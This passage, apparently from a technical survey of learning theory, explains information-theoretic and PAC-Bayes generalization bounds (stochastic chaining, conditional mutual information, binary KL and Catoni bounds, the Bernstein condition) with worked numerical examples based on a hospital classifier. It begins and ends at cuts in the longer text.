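*Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Zhou, Tian and Liu, 2022) reaches the right rate without a reference model. It uses a series of copies of W with less and less added noise, from one so noisy that it carries no information to W itself. The gap of W is the sum of the changes in the gap from each copy to the next. Each change is a difference between the losses of two similar models, so the noise in the readings mostly cancels, as it does in the excess loss.

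Each step contributes the square root of the product of its squared length and the information in the finer copy. As the copies approach W, the squared lengths roughly halve at each step, while the information grows by only about a third of a nat. The sum therefore converges to less than 13σ²/n. This bound uses information about the whole training set, yet it is finite even though I(W;S) is infinite. Using single-example information instead lowers the constant to 11. However, the method requires designing a suitable series of copies for each problem, and the one here relies on the normal distribution.

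The 2023 paper by the same three authors obtains the exact constant. It defines F as the population loss of W minus its loss on Zᵢ, and applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula separately for each value of Zᵢ. Once Zᵢ is fixed, (μ − Zᵢ)² does not vary, so there is no need to subtract it. The only term in F that still varies is 2(Zᵢ − μ)W.

The formula also allows any choice of reference distribution Q for W. Given Zᵢ, W is normal with mean μ + (Zᵢ − μ)/n and variance (n − 1)σ²/n². Zhou and colleagues take Q to be normal with the same variance but mean μ. The log ratio of the two densities is linear in W, and so is F, so the formula holds with equality. The average KL divergence is 1/(2(n − 1)) and the fluctuation term is 2λ²σ⁴(n − 1)/n². Adding them, dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives exactly 2σ²/n for every n ≥ 2. The result also covers weighted averages and averages with added normal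 noise.

If Q is the actual distribution of W, the KL divergence becomes I(W;Zᵢ) and the bound is only 0.25% too large at n = 100. (The printed formula has n − 1 where it needs n, which would put it slightly below the true gap.) Fixing Zᵢ first is essential, because otherwise F again includes the noise in Zᵢ. Zhou and colleagues describe a version without that step as asymptotically optimal too, but their formula for it comes to about σ²√(2/n), which is the slow rate.

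The exact match can also fail. Suppose each patient has two independent readings, with variances 1 and 9, and the loss adds the two squared errors. The true gap is 20/n, but the direct bound is 25.6/n. Zhou and colleagues recover the exact gap by bounding each reading's loss separately.

These are the figures for a single reading, in units of σ²:

| Bound | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.020 | 0.00020 |
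| Single-example, raw loss | 0.143 | 0.0141 |
| Single-example, excess loss (2025 version) | 0.029 | 0.00028 |
| Central condition, η = 1/(8σ²) and c = ½ | 0.070 | 0.00070 |
| Stochastic chaining, whole training set | 0.13 | 0.0013 |
| Stochastic chaining, single examples | 0.11 | 0.0011 |
| Exactly tight bound | 0.020 | 0.00020 |
| Lower bound | 0.010 | 0.00010 |

### Measuring information in blocks

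*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, February 2026) approaches the Gaussian mean from PAC-Bayes. MAC-Bayes bounds (MAC stands for "mean approximately correct") look like PAC-Bayes bounds but limit the average gap. The usual PAC-Bayes bound is infinite for an exact average, as it was for an exact cutoff, for any prior. Frey and colleagues split the training set into blocks of m examples and compare the prior with the distribution of W given one block. The divergence between the two is finite because the other blocks still act as noise.

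The example sets σ = 1 and caps the squared loss at 1. With a suitable prior, the average KL divergence for one block of m examples is m/(2(n − m)), which is infinite only when one block contains the whole training set. The bound on the gap is then 1/(2√(n − m)). This corrects a factor of √2 in the printed version. Blocks of one example give the smallest bound, but blocks of half the training set make it only about 40% larger.

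Blocks make the information finite, but the bounds still shrink too slowly as n grows. At n = 10,000 the best of these bounds is 0.005, while the true gap is about 0.4/n, or 0.00004. The bound applies to the raw loss, so it has the same weakness as the first single-example bound. Frey and colleagues get faster rates when the training loss goes to zero, but that can't happen here because no single number predicts noisy readings perfectly.

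They also prove that their bounds, like the single-example bounds, have no general high-probability version. In their counterexample, the learner finds a perfect model on most training sets and overfits drastically on a rare few. The bound on the average gap shrinks like 1/√n, but no bound that holds with probability 1 − δ and grows only logarithmically in 1/δ can shrink faster than about 1/log n.

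## A classifier that makes no training errors

Suppose some cutoff separates ill from healthy patients perfectly, and the hospital's algorithm always finds a cutoff that makes no errors on its training records. A learner whose training loss is always zero is called an interpolating learner. Its generalization gap equals its population loss, so a bound on either applies to both.

Zero training error allows a faster rate because an inaccurate rule is unlikely to get a perfect score by luck. A rule that is wrong on 5% of patients has only a 0.6% chance of making no errors on 100 records, and less than a one in 10²² chance on 1,000 records. Smaller errors in the estimated accuracy are much more common. On about one in six training sets of 10,000 records, a rule that is wrong on half of all patients looks at least half a percentage point better than it is.

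### Each error reveals a selection bit

For each pair in the supersample, a coin flip decides which member the learner trains on. An interpolating learner never misclassifies that member, so it misclassifies at most one member of each pair. If it does misclassify one, that must be the member it didn't train on, so the error reveals how the coin landed.

This leads directly to a bound. Someone who has the model and the supersample can find all the errors, say K of them, and read off K of the n flips. At most n − K bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has revealed at least K bits. The unused records are new to the model, so K averages n times the population loss. CMI is therefore at least n ln 2 times the population loss, or

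population loss ≤ CMI / (n ln 2).

Steinke and Zakynthinou prove this for all losses between 0 and 1, using the Donsker–Varadhan formula. In the choice between two useless predictors, a fluctuation term prevented a fast rate because it stayed large when λ grew in proportion to n. Their proof removes that term by letting F be λ times the loss on the unused records, minus a huge multiple of the training loss. The subtraction has no effect in the real run, where the training loss is zero. In the imaginary run, the flips are independent of the model, so an error is equally likely to fall on either member of its pair. An error on the unused member multiplies e^F by at most e^(λ/n), while an error on the training member makes e^F almost zero because of the penalty. The average of the two factors is at most e^(λ/n)/2, which is at most 1 when λ ≤ n ln 2. Setting λ = n ln 2 therefore removes the fluctuation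 term and leaves only CMI/λ.

For a hospital with 10,000 records and 1,000 possible cutoffs, the square-root bound on the gap was 1.9 percentage points. If the chosen cutoff makes no training errors, the new bound is 0.10 points.

*Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks* (Hellström and Durisi, 2020) extends the result from averages to individual training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior's average loss on the n unused records is at most (KL + log(1/δ))/(n ln 2), where KL is the divergence from the posterior to its average over all 2ⁿ possible selections. For a KL divergence of 10 nats, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.19 percentage points, while the paper's square-root bound is 5.9. The paper's fast-rate bounds for learners that make training errors replace ln 2 (about 0.69) with a constant below 0.37.

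### Why the constant is ln 2

No constant larger than ln 2 works for every interpolating learner. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) describes a learner that labels every training example correctly and everything else 1. Suppose 1 means ill, all patients are healthy, and no two patients have the same reading. The learner then has a training loss of zero and a population loss of 1. Every pair contains exactly one error, so the CMI is n bits, or n ln 2 nats, and the bound is exactly 1. A larger constant would make the bound smaller than the population loss.

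Because CMI is at most n bits, the new bound never exceeds 1. For an interpolating learner, it is smaller than the square-root CMI bound whenever the CMI is positive.

### From a bound to an exact identity

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) replaces the inequality with an equality by restricting what the observer sees. For each pair, the observer sees only the loss difference ΔLᵢ, the second member's loss minus the first member's, and not the model or the supersample.

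With losses of 0 and 1, the difference is 1, 0 or −1. If the learner trained on the first member, that member's loss is 0, so the difference is 1 when the learner misclassifies the second member and 0 otherwise. If the learner trained on the second member, the difference is −1 when it misclassifies the first and 0 otherwise. For either outcome of the coin, the unused member is a fresh draw, so the chance of a nonzero difference is the population loss.

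Wang and Mao treat this as a communication channel whose input is the selection bit Uᵢ and whose output is the loss difference. The observer starts with ln 2 nats of uncertainty about the bit. An output of 1 or −1 removes all of it. An output of 0 removes none, because it is equally likely for both values of the bit. The mutual information is therefore the population loss times ln 2, and averaging over the pairs gives

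population loss = (1/(n ln 2)) × the sum over i of I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ).

The derivation requires zero training error and a loss that is always 0 or 1. If the learner sometimes misclassifies a training record, a nonzero difference no longer shows which member it was trained on.

### The lowest ill reading as a cutoff

We rescale the marker readings to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that no two patients have the same reading. The learner uses the lowest reading among the ill patients in the training set as its cutoff, and flags everyone at or above it. If the training set contains no ill patients, it flags nobody. This is the mirror image of the earlier rule, which used the highest reading among the healthy patients.

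The learner makes no training errors, and it errs on a new patient only when that patient is ill and has a reading below every ill reading in the training set. This happens exactly when the new patient has the lowest ill reading among all n + 1 patients, counting the n in the training set. Each of the n + 1 patients is equally likely to have the lowest ill reading, so the expected population loss is at most 1/(n + 1). It is slightly lower only because all n + 1 patients may be healthy.

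The identity implies that each pair carries at most 1/(n + 1) bits of loss-difference information. The total over the n pairs is therefore at most n/(n + 1) bits, which is less than one bit for any training set size.

Wang and Mao also prove a square-root bound that uses the same mutual information. The bound is the average of √(2 I(ΔLᵢ;Uᵢ)), which equals √(2 ln 2/(n + 1)) here. At n = 10,000 the bound is 1.18 percentage points and the true error is 0.01 points, so the bound is 118 times too large. With a million records it would be about 1,200 times too large.

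An observer who also sees the supersample learns more. Consider the pair that contains the lowest ill reading of all 2n. If the learner had not trained on that patient, it would have misclassified that patient, so the absence of an error also reveals the flip. These are the totals for n = 10,000, assuming that ill patients are not rare:

| What the observer sees | Total information | Bound without a square root | Square-root bound |
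|---|---|---|---|
| Loss differences only | 1.00 bit | 0.010 points | 1.18 points |
| Loss differences and supersample | 1.58 bits | 0.016 points | 1.48 points |
| Model and supersample (CMI) | 2.00 bits | 0.020 points | 1.67 points |

The square root loosens the bound less if it is taken before averaging. One version of Wang and Mao's bound takes the square root separately for each supersample and then averages the results. For this learner it comes to about 3.3/n, or 0.033 points, which is a fast rate. In each supersample, almost all of the information is in a few pairs. The pair with the lowest ill reading carries 1 bit, the next 0.31 bits and the one after that 0.14 bits. Taking the square root changes numbers like these by a modest factor. Averaging first spreads the information evenly over 10,000 pairs, and the square root of each tiny share is far larger than the share itself. In Wang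 and Mao's tests of a linear classifier on artificial data with separable classes, the version that averages last was also tighter than the one that uses only loss differences.

### Leaving out one record

Computing CMI exactly for one supersample means considering all 2ⁿ possible training sets. Two papers avoid this with a smaller supersample. In *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022) take n + 1 records, leave out one at random, train on the rest, and measure how much information the losses on all n + 1 give about which one was left out. Rammal, Achille and colleagues (2022) independently proposed nearly the same measure in *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization*. Either measure requires only n + 1 training runs, which for n = 20 is 21 instead of about a million.

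An interpolating learner can make at most one error on the n + 1 records, and that error identifies the record left out of training, which provides log(n + 1) nats of information. Haghifam and colleagues prove that the population loss is at most the leave-one-out information divided by log(n + 1). If the observer sees the losses but not the records, the population loss equals this bound. For the cutoff learner at n = 10,000, the information with the records visible is 0.00102 nats. Dividing by 9.21 gives a bound of 0.011 percentage points, close to the true loss of 0.010.

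For learners that make training errors, the leave-one-out bound has a square root again. Lu and colleagues find that it then trades tightness for less computation. Even for the cutoff learner, their version gives 2.3 points, which is looser than the 1.67 points from CMI.

### Is the identity circular?

If the information is the error multiplied by a constant, measuring one is no easier than measuring the other. Haghifam and colleagues make this point about their own identity, and see no apparent advantage in studying the information for its own sake. For the cutoff learner, the symmetry argument gave the error first and the information followed from it, so the identity did not help show that the learner generalizes.

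The objection is right about the identity but doesn't apply to upper bounds on the information that come from the learner's structure. Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that the CMI of such a cutoff rule is at most 2 bits. This limit depends only on how the rule picks its cutoff, not on its errors. It implies a population loss of at most 2/n, which is twice the true value but still explains why the loss is small.

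Haghifam and colleagues recommend using the loosest bound that suffices, an idea they credit to Dziugaite and others. If a loose measure already explains the small error, a tighter one will too, but it won't add to the explanation. A loose measure can also fail for reasons unrelated to generalization. In one of their examples, a gap separates the healthy readings from the ill ones, and the learner records the entire training set in the spare decimal places of its cutoff. The error is still of order 1/n, but the model reveals every selection bit, so the CMI bound is 1. Only a measure based on predictions or losses can explain why this learner generalizes.

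Steinke and Zakynthinou also bound the CMI of whole families of learners. If a model depends on only k of its training examples, its CMI is at most k log(2n). They also show that every class of classifiers with VC dimension d has a learner that minimizes the training loss and has a CMI of at most d log n + 2. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cutoffs have d = 1, so at n = 10,000 the bound on the error is 0.16 percentage points, eight times the one from the direct calculation.

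The best achievable error for a class of VC dimension d is of order d/n, so the factor of log n is a weakness of the bound. Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every class has a learner with CMI of order d. *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) refuted this for proper learners, which must output a classifier from the class. For some classes, no function of d alone bounds the CMI of any proper learner. Haghifam and colleagues (2022) then reached the d/n rate with leave-one-out information, using an algorithm that can output classifiers outside the class.

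For the original supersample of n pairs, the question stayed open until October 2026. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, split the training set at random into five parts, train a classifier on each, and take a majority vote. They measure evaluated CMI, which replaces the model with its losses on the supersample. With a single classifier, the chance of error on each record is of order d/n, and the uncertainty about which records it gets wrong can be of order d log n. The vote is wrong on a record only if at least three classifiers are wrong. Each record belongs to only one of the five parts, so at least two of those classifiers could not have trained on it. This roughly squares the chance of error, and the total uncertainty falls to order d.

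The rate is optimal, but the constants are large. With a base learner whose error is at most d/m after training on m examples, Hanneke and Wang's theorem bounds the evaluated CMI by 9,600d, so even for d = 1 the bound on the error is vacuous until n reaches the tens of thousands. The vote can also misclassify some of its own training examples, at a rate of order d/n, so they can't simply divide the evaluated CMI by n ln 2 and instead use a bound that allows a few training errors.

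## A classifier that makes a few training errors, and the bounds taken from PAC-Bayes

Most trained classifiers misclassify a few training records, so the zero-error bound doesn't apply to them. A classifier with 1% training error should still get a better guarantee than one with 40%. If a fixed classifier errs with probability p, its error rate on n records has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square-root bound relies on Hoeffding's lemma, which allows for the largest possible variance, 1/(4n). At p = 3%, the true variance is about a ninth of that.

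PAC-Bayes researchers had bounds that exploit this by the early 2000s, and later authors carried them over to CMI.

### The PAC-Bayes forms

C denotes (KL + log(2√n/δ))/n, where KL is the divergence from posterior to prior and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With a KL of 10 nats, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, C is 0.0018.

McAllester's bound, from papers between 1998 and 2003, is nearly the same as the square-root PAC-Bayes bound given earlier:

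population loss ≤ training loss + √(C/2).

It adds 3.0 percentage points to the training loss, whatever the training loss is. Seeger and Langford replaced the difference between the losses with a binary KL divergence in 2001 and 2002, and Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), tightened the result to

d(training loss ‖ population loss) ≤ C.

Here d(q‖p) is the binary KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities q and p, and the bound on the population loss is the largest p that satisfies the inequality. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, treats this result as central because many others follow from it. McAllester's bound follows from it by Pinsker's inequality, d(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². When q and p are close, d(q‖p) is about (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)), so Pinsker's inequality is accurate near p = 1/2 and very loose near p = 0.

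If the hospital's classifier has 3% training error, McAllester's bound is 6.0% and the binary KL bound is 4.1%. With no training errors, d(0‖p) = −log(1 − p), so the binary KL bound on the population loss is 1 − e^(−C), which is a fast rate because it is less than C. This bound is 0.18%, compared with 3.0% from McAllester's.

Catoni's bound of 2007 weights the two terms. In its original form the user picks a number λ > 0 before seeing the data, and then

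population loss ≤ (1 − e^(−λ × training loss − (KL + log(1/δ))/n)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

This looks unlike the binary KL bound, but Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, show that the two are equally tight once λ may depend on the data. Applied to two coins, the Donsker–Varadhan formula says that d(q‖p) is the largest value, over all λ, of

−λq − log(1 − (1 − e^(−λ))p).

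If d(q‖p) is at most C, this expression is at most C for every λ, and rearranging it gives Catoni's bound with C in the exponent. We can therefore choose λ afterwards, but C includes an extra log(2√n), which is 5.3 nats at n = 10,000. This term comes from a step in Maurer's proof, where e^(n × d) averages at most 2√n for a model fixed in advance. For losses of 0 and 1, the average is also at least √n, so this method can't remove the logarithm.

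Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, Catoni's form implies a simpler weighted bound:

population loss ≤ (λ × training loss + C) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

At λ = log 2 this is 1.39 × training loss + 2C. An earlier bound by Thiemann and colleagues had 2 in both places. A large λ brings the weight on C down towards 1 and increases the weight on the training loss, so it suits classifiers that make very few errors. For the hospital's 3%, the best weights are about 1.18 and 3.5, and the bound is 4.2%. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also derive a version with no λ in it:

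population loss ≤ training loss + √(2 × training loss × C) + C.

This also comes to 4.2%. The square root now contains the training loss, so that term vanishes when the training loss does.

Tolstikhin and Seldin's 2013 empirical Bernstein bound replaces the training loss under the square root with a variance. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it adds √(V × KL/n) + KL/n to the training loss, where V is the variance of the losses on the training set, averaged over the posterior. For losses of 0 and 1, the variance is close to the training loss when errors are rare, so the bound changes little. The difference can be larger when losses take values between 0 and 1. If every patient's loss is between 0.28 and 0.32, the training loss is about 0.3 but V is at most 0.0004, so √V is at most about 1/27 of the square root of the training loss.

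### Weights on the selection bits

McAllester's form corresponds to the basic CMI bound, and Catoni's weighted form corresponds to Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound of 2 × training loss + 3 CMI/n. In *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds*, Hellström and Durisi derive a family of weighted bounds from an inequality about a single pair.

Fix a model and a pair of patients with losses a and b. A fair coin, tossed independently of the model, decides which one counts as the training record. Multiply the training record's loss by γ > 1, subtract the result from the unused record's loss, and call the difference D. It is never more than 1. For y ≤ λ, e^y is at most 1 + y + (e^λ − 1 − λ)y²/λ². Setting y = λD and averaging over the coin gives

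average of e^(λD) ≤ 1 + ((a + b)/2) × [ λ(1 − γ) + (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²) ].

The first term in the square brackets is negative because the training loss has the larger weight. The second comes from the fluctuations. The average is therefore at most 1 whenever

λ(1 − γ) + (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²) ≤ 0.

Multiplying over the n pairs and applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

population loss ≤ γ × training loss + CMI/(λn).

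In the proof for two useless predictors, a multiplier proportional to n left a fluctuation term that never shrank. Here the multiplier is λn, with λ fixed, but the extra weight on the training loss cancels the fluctuations because both terms in the bracket have the same factor, (a + b)/2. Hellström and Durisi point out that their square-root bounds come from an exponent that is quadratic in the test loss, and that this makes the slow rate unavoidable for those bounds.

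At γ = 1, no positive λ satisfies the constraint. When the training weight γ is slightly above 1, the largest allowed λ is about γ − 1, so γ = 1.01 puts a weight of about 100 on the information. At γ = 2, λ = 1/3 is allowed, which gives Steinke and Zakynthinou's bound. The largest possible λ is just under 0.37, at γ ≈ 2.4. Raising γ further increases the weights on both the training error and the information.

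The same inequality gives guarantees for individual training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior's average loss on the n unused records is at most γ × training loss + (KL + log(1/δ))/(λn). With 3% training error, a KL divergence of 10 nats, n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, this bound is 6.4% for γ = 2, and the corresponding square-root bound is 8.9%.

### The binary KL bound on the selection bits

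Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, carry over the Seeger–Maurer bound. Let B be the average information per pair, where each pair contributes the information that its two losses carry about its own selection bit, given the supersample. Then

d( training loss ‖ (training loss + population loss)/2 ) ≤ B.

The midpoint appears because the comparison run uses new coin tosses that are independent of the model. Each record in a pair is then equally likely to count as the training record, so the "training loss" in that run is, on average, halfway between the real training loss and the population loss.

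This bound has no log(2√n) term. It applies to averages, so λ can be chosen after everything else has been averaged, and the maximum over λ stays outside the average of the exponential. Maurer's result takes the maximum inside that average, which introduces a factor of at least √n. The version of the bound for individual training sets needs a log(2√n/δ)/n term.

With zero training loss, the binary KL bound becomes 2 − 2e^(−B), or about 2B. The zero-error bound is tighter, at B/log 2, or about 1.44B, but it no longer applies if the classifier makes even one training error. The binary KL bound barely changes in that case.

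### Three bounds at 0.01 nats per example

Suppose every pair carries 0.01 nats of information. The square-root bound is then the training loss plus √0.02 ≈ 0.141. The linear bound with γ = 2 and λ = 1/3 is 0.03 plus twice the training loss. The fourth column below uses the γ that gives the lowest linear bound in each row.

| Training loss | Square-root bound | Linear bound, γ = 2 | Linear bound, best γ | Binary KL bound |
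|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.151 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 | 0.230 | 0.178 | 0.195 |
| 0.2 | 0.341 | 0.430 | 0.304 | 0.321 |

With γ fixed at 2, the linear bound is tighter than the square-root bound until the training loss reaches 0.11. It is tighter than the binary KL bound only when the training loss is between about 0.005 and 0.034. Above that range, the linear bound is looser than the binary KL bound because it doubles the training loss.

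With the best γ, the linear bound is the lowest of the three for training losses between about 0.0035 and about 0.4. At a training loss of 0.1, the best γ is 1.31. This advantage depends on the information being small. With 0.1 nats per example, the binary KL bound is the lowest in all four rows.

Hellström and Durisi compare the bounds over a range of values and find that the binary KL bound is tightest for most small values of training loss and information, though there is a region where the linear bound is tightest. They also report that the square-root bound is tightest when both values are large. That can't be right under their assumption that every pair carries the same information, because applying Pinsker's inequality to the binary KL bound then gives exactly the square-root bound, which therefore can't be tighter. When the information varies between pairs, the square-root bound can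 be tighter, because it averages the square roots instead of taking the square root of the average.

### The price of a fixed training loss

For the hospital's classifier with 3% training error and a fixed CMI, the linear bound with γ = 2 levels off at 6% as n grows, while the true population loss approaches 3%. For any fixed γ above 1, the fast rate is only the rate at which the bound approaches a limit that is too high.

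The remedy is to let γ approach 1 as n grows. But λ is then about γ − 1, so the information term grows by a factor of 1/(γ − 1). Balancing the two costs gives, for small B,

population loss ≤ training loss + about 2√(training loss × B).

This bound converges to the right value at a slow rate. Its gap above the training error is smaller than the ordinary square-root bound's by a constant factor, about four when the training error is 3%. In the hospital's case, with 10 nats in total, the best γ gives 4.2% at n = 10,000 and 3.1% at n = 1,000,000, while the square-root CMI bound gives 7.5% and 3.4%.

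The term of order 1/n is the larger one only while B exceeds the training loss. Since B is the total information divided by n, the classifier must make fewer training errors than the number of nats it carries. With 10 nats and 3% training error, this holds only up to about 330 records. For a hospital with 10,000 records, the bound is far into the slow regime, even though it belongs to the "fast-rate" family.

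In *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021) consider this a serious weakness of the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, and add that it can affect even networks with no training errors. A PAC-Bayes bound for a network with continuous weights needs a random posterior, typically Gaussian noise around the trained weights, and the noisy networks do make errors on the training set. The loss inside the square root is the training loss of these noisy networks, so it isn't zero. The next section covers the theory of excess risk, which suggests that faster rates are often possible even when the training loss stays above zero.

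### One loss at a time, and corrections for variance and sharpness

The loss difference in each pair was enough for the exact identity at zero training error. It isn't enough for a weighted bound, because the difference between two losses doesn't determine one loss minus γ times the other. Wang and Mao get round this by watching only the first record in each pair. Half the time the learner trained on it, and half the time it didn't, so

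population loss − γ × training loss = 2 × average of (weight × first record's loss),

where the weight is 1 if the record was unused and −γ if the learner trained on it. The comparison run now involves a single loss and a fair coin, and its exponential average reaches its maximum at a loss of 0 or 1. At 0 it equals 1. At 1 it stays at or below 1 exactly when

e^λ + e^(−γλ) ≤ 2.

The resulting bound is

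population loss ≤ γ × training loss + (2/(λn)) × the sum over i of I(first loss in pair i; Uᵢ).

This condition allows larger values of λ than Hellström and Durisi's. At γ = 2, the upper limit on λ is 0.48, compared with 0.35 under theirs. As γ grows, this limit approaches log 2, so the bound approaches the one for zero training error instead of getting worse beyond γ = 2.4.

How the two bounds compare also depends on whether twice the single-loss information is more or less than the information in both losses, and it can be either. Suppose the two amounts are equal, as they roughly are when a pair's two losses are unrelated and carry little information. With 0.005 nats per single loss, Wang and Mao's bound with the best γ then gives 0.014, 0.041, 0.174 and 0.300 for the four training losses in the table, each lower than every other figure in its row.

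To get a formula without γ or λ, Wang and Mao replace the condition with a stricter one that they can solve. If J is the average single-loss information, then

population loss ≤ training loss + 4J + 4√(training loss × J).

This bound has the same form as the PAC-Bayes bounds above, but the simplification makes it much looser. At a training loss of 0.1 and J = 0.005, it gives 0.209, which is looser than the binary KL bound.

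They also propose two corrections for losses of 0 and 1, meant to help when the training loss isn't zero. The first bounds the gap by c × V plus an information term, where V is a kind of variance, the average of

(loss on a training example − (1 + a) × training loss)²

for some a between 0 and 1. Expanding the square gives V = training loss − (1 − a²) × (average squared training loss). The second correction replaces the overall training loss inside the square with the expected loss on that example, averaged over the models that training might produce when the example is in the training set. Wang and Mao call this sharpness, since it is related to the idea that networks generalize well when small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

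Wang and Mao argue that the variance version is tighter than the weighted bound for fixed constants, because it subtracts the squared training loss. But the two bounds allow different constants. Their proof of the variance version requires e^λ + e^(−(1 + ca²)λ) ≤ 2, which is also the condition for a weighted bound with γ = 1 + ca². That weighted bound adds ca² × training loss to the training loss. The variance version adds c × V, which is at least as much, because a squared error rate never exceeds the error rate and so V is at least a² × training loss.

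As proved, the variance version can't beat the weighted bound with the best γ. With a training loss of 0.1, J = 0.005, c = 1 and a = 0.5, the variance version gives 0.243, and the weighted bound with the same λ gives 0.175. The same argument applies to sharpness. In Wang and Mao's experiments, the corrected bounds usually do better than the formula without γ, but the simplification had already made that formula a good deal looser.

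They also say, incorrectly, that V can be zero when the training loss isn't, which would make the correction valuable. If V is zero, every training example has a loss of exactly (1 + a) times the average, which is possible only if the average is zero. The variance and sharpness versions therefore don't remove the penalty for a nonzero training loss.

### Losses without an upper limit

All the bounds so far in this section assume losses between 0 and 1. If the loss is instead the cost of a wrong diagnosis, it has no fixed maximum, and a few very expensive cases, too rare to show up in the training set, could account for most of the population loss. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024) show in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* how the rate depends on the assumptions made about such cases. They assume that for every model the p-th moment (the average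 of loss^p) is at most some number m.

The method, which they take from Alquier's doctoral thesis, caps every loss at a threshold t. The capped loss lies between 0 and t, so a weighted bound applies to it, with an information term of about t × C. The part of the loss above the cap averages at most m/((p − 1)t^(p − 1)), by Markov's inequality. A higher cap makes the first term larger and the second smaller. Their sum is smallest at t = (m/C)^(1/p), where it is

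(p/(p − 1)) × m^(1/p) × C^((p − 1)/p).

If the KL divergence stays bounded, this shrinks like n^(−(p − 1)/p), apart from logarithms. The rate is 1/√n for p = 2, n^(−2/3) for p = 3 and n^(−3/4) for p = 4, and it approaches 1/n as p grows. Alquier had set the cap at √n for every p, which gives a rate of 1/√n even when higher moments are bounded. For m = 1, n = 10,000 and p = 4, that cap is 100, whereas a cap of about (mn)^(1/p) is 10.

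For a classifier with zero training loss, C = 0.001 and m = 1, the bound is about 0.063 when p = 2, 0.0075 when p = 4 and 0.0022 when p = 10. The bound depends on the confidence level through log(1/δ), as it does for bounded losses. Some earlier bounds for heavy-tailed losses depend on 1/δ instead. At 95% confidence, 1/δ is 20 and log(1/δ) is about 3.

The paper also has a refinement that sets losses above the cap to zero instead of reducing them to the cap. This lowers the training term, but the printed formula leaves out part of the tail. Its constant is therefore too small for p > 2, though the omission doesn't affect the rate.

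Knowing more moments makes only the information term shrink faster. The training loss still has a weight above 1, so if a classifier's training loss stays above zero, its bound either levels off above the true loss or approaches it at a slow rate, even if all its losses are bounded.

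## Learning from noisy labels, where excess risk sets the rate

Suppose some cutoff separates ill patients from healthy ones perfectly, but each label in the hospital's records is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of everything else. New patients' labels are wrong just as often, so the best cutoff has a population loss of 10%. The learner picks the cutoff with the fewest training errors, or the lowest if several tie. Its training loss stays near 10% however many records it has, so the bounds in the previous section approach the population loss only at a rate of 1/√n.

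The true gap shrinks much faster. As the cutoff moves away from its correct position, each record it passes adds a training error with probability 0.9 and removes one with probability 0.1. The number of training errors is therefore a random walk that drifts upwards in both directions, and its minimum is rarely more than a few records from the correct position. For large n, the excess risk is about 1.14/n and the gap is about 1.38/n. At n = 10,000, the gap is 0.014 percentage points, compared with 0.010 without label noise.

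The noise has so little effect because it changes the losses of the learned cutoff and the best cutoff by almost the same amount. Most of it therefore cancels when we subtract the best cutoff's loss, as it did for the Gaussian mean.

### The Bernstein condition

As before, let r be a model's excess loss on a new patient (its loss minus the best model's), so that the average of r is its excess risk. A learning problem satisfies the Bernstein condition with exponent β, between 0 and 1, and constant B ≥ 1 if every model in the class has

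average of r² ≤ B × (average of r)^β.

The condition requires a model with small excess risk to have nearly the same loss as the best model on each patient. For bounded losses, the condition with β = 1 implies the central condition from the section on the Gaussian mean.

The noisy cutoff problem satisfies the Bernstein condition with β = 1. Suppose a cutoff disagrees with the best one on a fraction q of patients. The excess loss r is 0 where the two agree. Where they disagree, r is 1 if the patient's label is correct and −1 if it is wrong. The average of r² is therefore q, and with 10% of labels wrong, the average of r is 0.9q − 0.1q = 0.8q. The ratio of these averages is 1/0.8 for every such cutoff, so B = 1.25. For a general noise rate p below one half, B = 1/(1 − 2p), which equals 1 when there is no noise.

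The two useless rules from earlier fail the condition for every β above 0, because r averages zero but r² averages one half. If their error rates are 49.5% and 50.5% instead, the condition holds with β = 1, but B is 50.

Values of β between 0 and 1 arise when labels are least reliable near the cutoff, as they might be for borderline patients. Suppose readings are uniform between 0 and 1, the correct cutoff is 0.5, and the chance of a wrong label falls linearly from one half at the cutoff to zero at either end. A cutoff at distance u from the correct one disagrees with it on a fraction u of patients, so r² averages u. The excess risk is only u², because most of these patients have nearly random labels. The average of r² is the square root of the excess risk, so β = ½ and B = 1.

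### A fast rate that allows training errors

For losses between 0 and 1, Grünwald and colleagues prove that the average gap satisfies

gap ≤ min(1, 2β) × training excess + 4 × (7.2B × CMI/n)^(1/(2 − β)),

as long as the quantity in the last brackets is below 1. The training excess (the learner's average training loss minus the best model's) is again never positive for a learner that minimizes the training loss, so only the information term remains. Its exponent depends on β in the same way as under the weaker central condition, from a slow rate at β = 0 to a fast rate at β = 1. Every problem with bounded losses satisfies the condition with β = 0, so the slow rate is always available.

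The proof starts from a single pair in the supersample. A coin decides which patient is the training record and which is unused. For any fixed model and any η up to ¼,

average of exp( η(r_unused − r_training) − 3.6η² r_unused² ) ≤ 1.

Combining the n pairs with the Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

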